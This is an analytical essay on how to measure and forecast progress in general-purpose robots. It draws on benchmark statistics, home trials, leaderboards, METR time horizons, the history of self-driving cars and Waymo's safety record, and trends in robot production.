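Sprinting is an exception because a track and a stopwatch give every robot the same test. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the winning time for 100 metres fell from over 20 seconds in 2025 to under 9.58 seconds, Usain Bolt's world record, in August 2026, according to the broadcaster SBS. But the sprinters had trouble braking and slammed into a thick mat past the finish line. Running fast also has little to do with most jobs, where performance is much harder to measure. In OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter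 record again as sparks fly* (2026), the roboticist Jonathan Hurst says true progress will show in warehouses and factories, where humanoids work on their own for hours and produce economic value.

### Why a fair test is hard to build

An image model gives one answer per picture, so testers can score it on a stored set of pictures. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that stored recordings cannot give a robot's success rate, because they do not show whether the robot would recover from its own errors. Testers have to run the robot or a simulation of it.

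Trials on a real robot are hard to repeat exactly, because somebody has to put everything back before each one and a dropped towel never lands the same way twice. Laboratories also own different robots, and the position of a sensor, looseness in the joints or heat in the motors can affect the result more than the model does. A contest between two companies' humanoids, perhaps with each loading a dishwasher in the same test kitchen, would therefore compare the machines as well as their software. Major companies also have little reason to enter one, since they could lose much more than they could gain.

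Simulation avoids the need for physical resets, but handling objects is hard to simulate accurately, and simulated scenes usually lack the noise of real sensors and motors. There are also so many simulated benchmarks that developers can choose the ones on which their model does best.

Simple simulated tests stop being informative once most models pass them. Codesota's *Robotics, measured honestly* (2026), an online register of benchmarks, lists pick-and-place as essentially solved and long manipulation tasks as still below 50 per cent. Yet a roboticist who ran a pick-and-place contest at Meta thinks the field is still fairly bad at the real version, fetching any object a person names from anywhere in a home. Both judgements can be right, because a benchmark covers only a fixed set of objects and scenes.

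Companies choose which of their results to publish. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in which a humanoid made by Figure moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours. That is about 72 parts an hour and good evidence of sustained work, but a forecaster would also want to know how often a person had to step in.

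### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot succeeds in every one of n trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of such a run is p^n. Testers can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would make the run less than 5 per cent likely. The lowest rate they cannot rule out is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 86 per cent, at a one-sided confidence level of 95 per cent, and so fail one time in seven. Alibaba's Qwen model scored 10 out of 10 at putting objects in a basket, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 74 per cent.

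| Success rate to be shown | Trials needed with no failures | Testing time at five minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 | 250 hours |

A single failure raises the last requirement from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700. Comparing two robots also takes many trials. If one succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, testers need nearly 400 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 trials each, the worse robot will quite often score higher.

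The more steps a chore has, the more reliable the robot must be at each one. A robot that cannot recover from a mistake must succeed at each step 99.95 per cent of the time to finish 99 per cent of 20-step chores. Showing that success rate for even one step would take about 6,000 trials without a failure.

These calculations treat the trials as independent and typical of the robot's future work. Twenty trials on one table are weaker evidence about homes in general than one trial in each of 20 homes. Robots at work produce far more trials than a laboratory can, but on a narrow range of jobs. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99 per cent passing quality checks. Despite their number, these trials provide very little evidence about how well the machines would fold shirts.

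### Epoch AI's assessment

Rivière and Denain had no common score to use, so in their February 2026 assessment they judged 14 tasks one at a time. For each task they looked for the best robot of any shape, excluding those that follow a script or depend on a remote operator. They then rated each task on a five-level scale, using public evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

| Level | What it means | Tasks |
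|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots show most of the required skills with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
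| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task for real, within a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their economic value | Picking varied warehouse items, navigating underwater |

Three of the four deployed tasks involve moving around. Navigation requires less precision than handling objects because a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. The fourth task is warehouse picking, where the operator can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, works in an area closed to people and calls for help with items it cannot manage.

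Few demonstrations included new objects or places. Among household tasks, the main exceptions were laundry and tidying, which Physical Intelligence's models had done in homes that weren't in their training data. Even the demonstrations of precision may not transfer to new situations. One of the company's robots turned a key in a lock, but it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole. This suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on that lock.

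Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In a business, the longer hours only partly make up for the slower speed. A 20-hour day makes up for being two and a half times slower than a person on an eight-hour shift, but a robot ten times slower would do only a quarter of that person's work. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can leave the robot to work.

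Epoch AI's assessment is the best public survey of what robots can do, but it doesn't show a rate of progress. It covers only one date and has no unit for measuring the distance between levels. If Epoch AI repeated it every year with the same tasks, forecasters could at least count how many tasks had moved to a higher level.

### The Humanoid Olympics

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, by the roboticist Benjie Holson, proposed a contest in chores in response to the 2025 games in Beijing. Holson thought that folding laundry happened to suit existing techniques and that a generally useful robot would need new ones. The contest had five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task, and the tasks ranged from wiping a counter to peeling an orange. Holson expected robots to manage some of the bronze tasks in a month or two and the hardest tasks after a year or more.

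Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks in about three months. Its researchers adapted an existing model, π0.6, with under nine hours of new data for most tasks (*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, 2025). The robot succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average and got 72 per cent of the way through a typical task. A standard vision-language model trained on the same task data, but not pretrained on robot data, never succeeded and averaged 9 per cent progress.

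The same result therefore supports both the claim that robots beat most of the challenge and the claim that they failed about half the time. Holson awards medals for a first success, so they measure whether a robot can do a task at all. Physical Intelligence had not tried to maximise reliability, so the 52 per cent success rate is a poor estimate of what the model could reach with more work on each task. Holson has since published a harder set of challenges, which keeps the contest interesting but makes results difficult to compare from year to year.

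### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure ran the most careful company test so far in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested whether its humanoid, using a new model called Helix 2.5, could tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Without pretraining on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, the same robot with the same task data succeeded in 9 per cent of trials.

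Figure scored the trials strictly. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology desk, a tidying trial counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person made it a failure. The evaluators did not know which model they were scoring. If the 420 trials were independent, the true success rate would lie between about 52 and 61 per cent. The uncertainty is wider than that because each home had about 14 trials, and one awkward bedroom can cause several of them to fail.

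Whole-task scoring makes a robot look worse than step-by-step scoring does. A robot that gets each of 14 toys into a basket 96 per cent of the time, with one try at each, gets all 14 in about 56 per cent of the time, and a company could truthfully publish either number.

The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it on all three chores with data from other places. Other roboticists dispute the claim and say the model does not really generalise, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The earlier training may be part of the reason. The test is good evidence that the robot can do familiar chores in new rooms, but it did not cover new kinds of work. It also took place in rented homes with no customers, so it would not by itself move tidying above Epoch AI's "validated in the lab" level.

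A trend drawn through results like these could easily mislead. In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at about 88 per cent of household tasks. Five months later, Figure's robot failed at 44 per cent. The two figures come from different tasks, robots and scoring rules, so the drop between them doesn't measure progress.

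### What the shared tests show

Several groups have tried to build tests that anyone can enter. BEHAVIOR-1K offers a thousand simulated household tasks and was the basis of a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* compares three leaderboards that were still adding models in 2026.

| Leaderboard | Where the trials happen | Who runs them | Leading models |
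|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120 | Simulation | NVIDIA staff | An NVIDIA model, with π0.5 second |
| RoboArena | Real robot arms | Volunteers in different laboratories | Spirit, a Chinese VLA with few trials so far, and models such as DreamZero |
| MolmoSpaces | Simulation, including mobile robots | An open platform from the research institute AI2 | A mixed group, including planners that use foundation models |

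RoboArena deals with differences between laboratories by having a volunteer try two models on the same robot and task and judge which did better. Combining many of these comparisons gives a ranking without anyone having to copy a scene exactly. Some teams gamed the ranking by volunteering as evaluators and then leaving many of their assigned comparisons unfinished. The organisers now mark models with few trials.

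Pairwise ratings also have a built-in limit for forecasting. In the Elo system used in chess, the expected score of model A against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Only the difference matters. If every model became twice as reliable overnight, the ratings might hardly move, so they show who is ahead without showing how good the leader is. Old models that stay in the pool can serve as a fixed reference, which makes the persistence of π0.5 interesting. Physical Intelligence released it in 2025, and it was still near the top of RoboLab-120 long after a language model of the same age would have dropped down the rankings.

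That could mean robot learning is progressing slowly, but there are other explanations. π0.5 trained on tens of thousands of hours of robot data that many newer entrants lack, and most of the tasks on these leaderboards are variations on pick-and-place. Many of the strongest company models are also missing from the leaderboards. NVIDIA's staff run every trial on RoboLab-120 themselves, which prevents cheating but keeps the list short. Cost limits the other leaderboards. About 60 teams entered the earlier contest at Meta, and the organisers tested three of them on a physical robot that cost $25,000.

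The clearest trend comes from holding the robot's own model (the VLA) fixed and changing the general AI model that supervises it. Anthropic found that newer general models are better at recognising when a movement proposed by the VLA will fail, and less likely to accept its proposals uncritically. Early supervisors destroyed most of the VLA's value. The best recent ones lose only a little, and the strongest bring a net gain on tasks the VLA cannot do alone. General models have therefore become better at judging movements from one generation to the next, but the VLA still has to make them.

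### Can time horizons measure robots?

AI agents do tasks as varied as a robot's, and METR's time horizons put them all on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its chance of success, p:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

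In METR's original data, the horizon at 80 per cent success was roughly a fifth of the horizon at 50 per cent, which implies a β of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50 per cent would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of up to about three minutes, and 99.9 per cent only on tasks of up to about 12 seconds. The curve is not trustworthy that far from 50 per cent, but it illustrates how a model with a long time horizon can still fall far short in work that needs high reliability.

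In July 2025 METR extended the method to other fields, including self-driving. It describes the trends as similarly exponential, but with different absolute horizons. A forecaster might conclude that robots are improving along the same kind of curve as coding agents, only from a lower starting point.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine, and in manual work they often aren't. Physical Intelligence relates this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as picking up a chess piece, can be very hard for machines that play chess well. A person can put in a screw in seconds, but the Qwen model failed in all ten attempts. A Dyna robot, however, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate. A curve fitted to tasks like these could be flat or even slope the wrong way, leaving no meaningful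 50 per cent point.

Tight tolerances, soft materials and unfamiliar objects seem to affect a task's difficulty for robots more than its length does. Even specialists have trouble ranking manual tasks by difficulty. Holson rated using a key (gold medal) as harder than making a peanut butter sandwich (silver), but Physical Intelligence's researchers, who have had robots do both, think the sandwich is harder. Length may still be useful for comparing tasks of the same kind, since picking up 30 toys gives a robot more chances to fail than picking up 15.

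### Forecasting without a trend line

Without an agreed trend line for robots, forecasters can borrow the rate of progress from language models, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the rate they borrow. Suppose robots could reliably do jobs that take a person one minute. Reaching an eight-hour shift would require the length of those jobs to double about nine times. That takes three years at four months per doubling and twelve years at sixteen months. No robot benchmark has run long enough on fixed tasks to show which rate is closer. Borrowing a rate is easiest to defend for the part of the work that general models already do, such as planning a chore or noticing that a grasp is about to fail.

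The other way is to judge from demonstrations, and Holson's experience shows that this can make a forecaster too pessimistic. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he had expected the tasks with keys and peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, apparently by watching how the gripper's rubber and the bread deformed. He shortened his estimate for the arrival of home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

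Holson also warns that the same robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. A forecaster who watches only the successful video will miss these limits and expect useful robots too soon. One who relies on the public leaderboards may expect them too late, because a company could greatly improve its private models without changing π0.5's place in the rankings.

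Measuring a trend may get somewhat easier. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans with NIST, the US standards institute, for a range of humanoid challenges at the IEEE Humanoids conference in Santa Clara on 6 to 9 December 2026. Repeating the same tasks under the same rules a year later would start to show a trend, which a single event cannot do.

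## What do self-driving cars suggest about general-purpose robots?

Driving is the one physical skill with a long public record of both forecasts and results. Researchers demonstrated self-driving cars decades ago, executives predicted when they would go on sale, and a driverless service now carries paying passengers. Forecasters can therefore measure how long it took to go from a convincing demonstration to a working service, and ask whether robots with hands will take as long.

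### Demonstrations and missed dates

In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself about 98 per cent of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brake. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over about 140 miles of desert, and the best entry travelled a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google began its self-driving project, later renamed Waymo, in 2009. In 2015 the project sent a blind man through Austin with nobody else in the car.

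Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be riding in self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022, and Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020.

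Brin's forecast came closest. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers.

Waymo's ride service grew quickly once it worked, but not as quickly as some observers expected. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that rides rose from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. It suggested that Waymo would probably reach a million a week by early 2026 if that rate continued. In November 2026, the company still described its total as more than half a million.

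### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's fleet of about 4,500 cars provides half a million rides a week, or roughly 16 per car per day. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The second figure is based on small numbers, about 3 crashes compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

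Independent researchers have reached similar results with less data. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The rate of police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's own mistakes were almost always overcautious, such as stopping on a freeway.

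Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and its worst recent problems have been on freeways. The company began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered another closed stretch of road, near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

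Two recalls followed, each covering all 4,488 cars. One dealt with cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had corrected the software before it filed the notice. The other dealt with cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The company had recorded eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, none with a collision or injury. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a coned-off lane within days.

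An earlier fix may have failed too. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that federal regulators are now investigating whether the fix worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed it.

### Why a working car was not yet a service

Engineers often measure reliability in nines. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds one nine and cuts failures tenfold. For driving, each added nine means ten times as many miles between failures. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. A car that makes a mistake every 100 miles can look impressive in a video, but if every mistake led to a serious crash, the car would need almost five more nines to match human drivers. Most mistakes do no harm,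 so the requirement is lower, but it is still far beyond what a demonstration can show.

Each nine is hard to gain because the remaining failures are rare. After a tenfold improvement, developers have to drive ten times as far to see the same number of failures. Waymo's closed-lane problem is an example. Waymo said earlier in 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days is about one for every 2 million miles on all roads, which would take a typical American motorist about 170 years to drive. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving AI team, said in a 2025 interview that every nine takes the same amount of work. If so, the developers of a system that is 99 per cent reliable may still have most of the work ahead of them.

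Proving that a car is safe takes even more driving. If serious crashes happen at random at a rate r per mile, the chance of having none in M miles is e^(-rM). To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe as people, a company needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less when r is the human rate:

M = 3 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ 0.21 million ≈ 14 million miles

A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need about three years to cover that distance, without a single serious crash. Showing that the car is ten times safer than people would take 140 million miles. Deaths are rarer than serious crashes, at a little over one per 100 million miles on US roads, so showing that the car is at least as safe as people by that measure would take about 250 million miles, nearly as far as Waymo had driven in total by June 2026. A company therefore cannot prove the most important part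 of its safety case on the road before it launches, and has to rely on simulation, test tracks and cars with a safety driver.

The software also keeps changing. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions, because today's system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. US regulators also require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

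Waymo made the problem easier by restricting where it drives. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see this as a limitation of the safety data, because the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's cars have Level 4 automation, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, in all conditions, and none exists yet. Even at Level 4, remote staff help when a car runs into trouble.

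Regulation probably explains less of the delay than reliability does. Waymo was running cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads near Phoenix in 2017, but took three more years to open the service to everyone. The freeway suspension is different, because California will not lift it until Waymo shows its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### Turning miles into a time horizon

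A rate of improvement would be more useful than a list of dates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates one for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives while a person stays ready to take over. The data give the average distance between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the person takes control. They come from a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with data from two tracking apps. METR left out software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight.

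To turn distance into time, METR assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. A car that averaged 400 miles between disengagements, half of them on each kind of road, would therefore average 10 hours. If disengagements are equally likely at any moment, the chance of driving for a time t without one is

P(t) = e^(-t/k)

where k is the average time between them. The chance falls to 50 per cent when t equals k·ln 2, or about 0.69k, so this car's time horizon would be 6.9 hours. That may sound close to a working day, but a person would still have to take over on about one 20-minute trip in 30. With half a million rides a week, that would be more than 16,000 interruptions.

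METR found that FSD's horizon doubled about every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year). In software, mathematics and science questions, AI horizons were doubling every two to six months. The difference becomes very large when a system needs several more nines of reliability. A thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, which is almost 17 years at 20 months each and a little over three years at four months each.

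| Doubling time | Ten times more reliable | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 months | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 20 months | 5.5 years | 11 years | 17 years |

A thousandfold improvement could take a robot from needing human help once an hour to needing it once every 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

The 20-month figure is rough. METR warns that people may use FSD only where they expect it to work well, which would make the horizon look too long. If owners also began using newer versions on harder roads, the data would understate the improvement. METR's bigger worry is that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla and does not publish the data needed for a similar estimate. The trend therefore describes Tesla's FSD up to 2025 rather than the best that self-driving technology could do.

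### Plenty of data, slow progress

Car companies had far more data than robot developers have now. By Tesla's count, its customers had driven more than 3 billion miles with FSD by spring 2025. At 40 miles an hour, that is 75 million hours, about 150 times the size of the dataset used to train GEN-1, Generalist's robot model. Tesla uploads only part of what its cars record. Still, Tesla did not launch the first driverless service, which suggests that hours of data were not the main obstacle.

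Waymo reached driverless operation first, with much less data. By early 2020 it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, or roughly half a million hours, which is close to the size of GEN-1's dataset. It also used laser sensors, detailed maps, billions of simulated miles and a small, carefully chosen service area. A company can apparently make up for a shortage of data by narrowing the problem, which is also how warehouse robots came into use.

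The Tesla comparison fits Aude Billard's argument that only data containing something new are worth collecting. Most miles are uneventful, and a billion of them may include very few police officers directing traffic around a crash. But the comparison is a limited test of scaling, because for most of the 2010s engineers wrote much of a car's decision-making by hand and used learning mainly to recognise objects. Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network only around the start of 2024. Slow progress before then shows that having large driving logs was not enough, but we can infer little from it about how fast a large model improves when it learns to drive directly from such logs.

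### Where robots have it easier

The biggest advantage robots have over self-driving cars is that many of their mistakes do little harm. Human drivers go 4.8 million miles, on average, between serious crashes, which is about 160,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters drop something a few times an hour, and customers still pay for them. Matching the human drivers' record would require roughly half a million times as long between failures, or 19 doublings. At 20 months each, those doublings would take more than 30 years, but a parcel sorter is useful without any of them. A business can also check the quality of such a robot in days, because failures are common enough to count.

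Robots can also work where there are no people to hurt. Mining shows how much this matters, because the task is still driving, but mine owners control the roads, the traffic and who is allowed near the trucks. Komatsu had driverless trucks in commercial use at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, twelve years before Waymo opened its service in Phoenix. Rivière and Denain report that Caterpillar and Komatsu have now deployed thousands of autonomous vehicles in remote mining areas.

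Robot developers also start with much better models than self-driving developers did. When Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, neural networks could not recognise ordinary objects well. Robot models are now built from models that can already recognise a mug and follow a written instruction, and Anthropic found that general models are getting better at supervising robot models. But strong general models have not eliminated rare failures. Waymo has the same parent company as Google DeepMind, yet its cars were still driving into closed lanes in November 2026.

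### Where robots have it harder

A car has two main controls, steering and speed. A human-like hand has around 20 joints, and a robot with two such hands has to coordinate them with two arms and often a moving base. The joints usually move together in a few familiar patterns, so controlling them is easier than if each moved independently, but the robot can still get a movement slightly wrong in many more ways than a car can.

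Rivière and Denain say navigation matured before manipulation partly because a driver tries to avoid contact, while a robot hand has to touch things to be useful. Avoiding contact also makes driving easier to simulate. Waymo could practice billions of miles in simulation because other cars mostly need to look and move realistically.

General-purpose robots would also face more varied tasks than self-driving cars do. Driving is a single job, with painted lanes, standard signs and a written code that most people follow. Homes have no such standards, and a household robot may have to wash a pan, fold a sheet and find the cat's medicine in the same afternoon. A robot that could do any chore in any home would be equivalent to a Level 5 car, which nobody has built despite decades of work on driving alone.

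Some of a household robot's failures would also be dangerous. It would work near children, stairs and hot pans, without the closed-off area that protects people from warehouse machines. A self-driving car can usually respond to a problem by stopping, although that is dangerous on a freeway. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over and could land on someone.

### How long a delay does this support?

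The answer depends on which stage of self-driving corresponds to robots today. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 cleaned kitchens in unfamiliar homes in 2025. If robots take as long from that date as self-driving cars took to get from a comparable stage to public driverless service, the first public service by robots that do household chores unsupervised could arrive at a wide range of dates, depending on the stage chosen.

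| Stage of self-driving | Years until the Phoenix service in 2020 | Same delay after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-country trip, 1995 | 25 | 2050 |
| Vehicles finish the desert race, 2005 | 15 | 2040 |
| Google starts its project, 2009 | 11 | 2036 |
| First passenger rides alone, 2015 | 5 | 2030 |

Comparing today's robots to the self-driving cars of 2015 looks too generous. Google let a blind passenger ride alone that year because it expected the trip to succeed, while Figure's humanoid failed 44 per cent of its household trials in September 2026. The 1995 comparison looks too harsh, since the minivan's computer could only steer and today's robot models do far more of the job. That leaves about 11 to 15 years, less whatever time better AI models save, which could be a lot. Even then, the Phoenix service covered only part of one metropolitan area, so the household equivalent would be a robot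 that does a short list of chores in homes its maker has approved.

The delay is much shorter for work in closed-off areas where mistakes do little harm, and robots already do some warehouse picking. A forecaster who applied the robotaxi timeline to all physical work would wrongly predict that robots could not yet do such jobs.

One case cannot support a precise forecast because it doesn't show how much such delays usually vary. Even within driving, as the mining trucks show, the setting made a difference of more than a decade. Forecasters also tend to choose self-driving as their reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one, because its delays were so public. Overlooking technologies that arrived on time may make their forecasts too pessimistic. On the other hand, a timeline based on Waymo alone may be too optimistic, because Waymo is one of the companies that succeeded.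 General Motors gave up on its robotaxi business in 2024 after spending billions of dollars.

The history of self-driving cars casts serious doubt on any forecast that puts unsupervised robots in ordinary homes a year or two after a good demonstration, but it is too weak a guide to choose between five years and fifteen. Two or three years of published data on how often household robots need help would be better evidence, because they would measure the rate of improvement directly.

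## Once robots work, how quickly could enough be built?

If a company developed software tomorrow that let humanoids do housework, the software could spread almost at once, but only tens of thousands of humanoids would exist to run it. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, says in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that besides building a working prototype, a maker faces the separate challenges of designing a version for mass production and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance.

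Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 how long it might take to build enough robots. They looked at current production trends, how fast factories have responded to past emergencies, and which parts would run out first.

### Production and shipments so far

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
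| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. If it continued to 2031, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids a year. But going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than doubling an output of half a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more because customers use those robots for inspection and security.

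Humanoid output has continued to grow quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. The firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). That is as many as in all of 2025. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

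Other counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry committee that claims over 40,000 from China alone. The counts may differ partly because they define shipments differently. Morgan Stanley's forecasts, for example, leave out robots made for prototypes, trials or a company's own use, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

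Few of these robots do the kind of work that automation forecasts are about. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 per cent of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19 per cent to greeting and serving the public, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots, and Infox.ru reports that industrial use still consists mostly of pilots. IDC's breakdown is similar, with 69 per cent going to research and education, performances and government data-collection centres, down from 83.8 per cent in 2025. A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, puts "industrial and commercial" use at over 70 per cent in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. That category could include robots rented out to perform at shopping centres,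 so the firms may disagree less than their figures suggest.

Government support also makes sales a poor guide to how useful the robots are. Fortune (2026) reports that many of China's orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises. Wang estimates in *Humanoid robot production surges* (2026) that only about 10 per cent of the humanoids made in 2025 were put to real-world use, mostly in small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or suppliers.

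Forecasters have nevertheless tended to expect too few shipments. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) predicted 38,000 a year by 2030, but manufacturers shipped more than that in the first nine months of 2026. In April, IDC (2026) forecast 510,000 a year by 2030, and by September it had raised this to over 750,000. Wang, who counts only robots doing real work, expects large-scale commercial use to begin after 2032.

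### What a surge in demand could do

Denain and Rivière assume that if robots could do most manual tasks, customers would buy nearly every robot on offer and money would no longer limit production. To estimate how much faster output could then grow, they collected cases in which a war suddenly increased demand for a complicated product. The table gives the factor by which annual output grew each year, before and after demand jumped. The acceleration is the second factor divided by the first.

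| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

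Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the fastest case and the slowest. Quadruped production doubles every ten months, so it is multiplied by 2^(12/10), or about 2.3, each year. Applying the acceleration gives

2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2 and 2.3 × 2.2 ≈ 5.1

At those rates, output doubles every seven months or every five, close to the five to eight months that Denain and Rivière report. They estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

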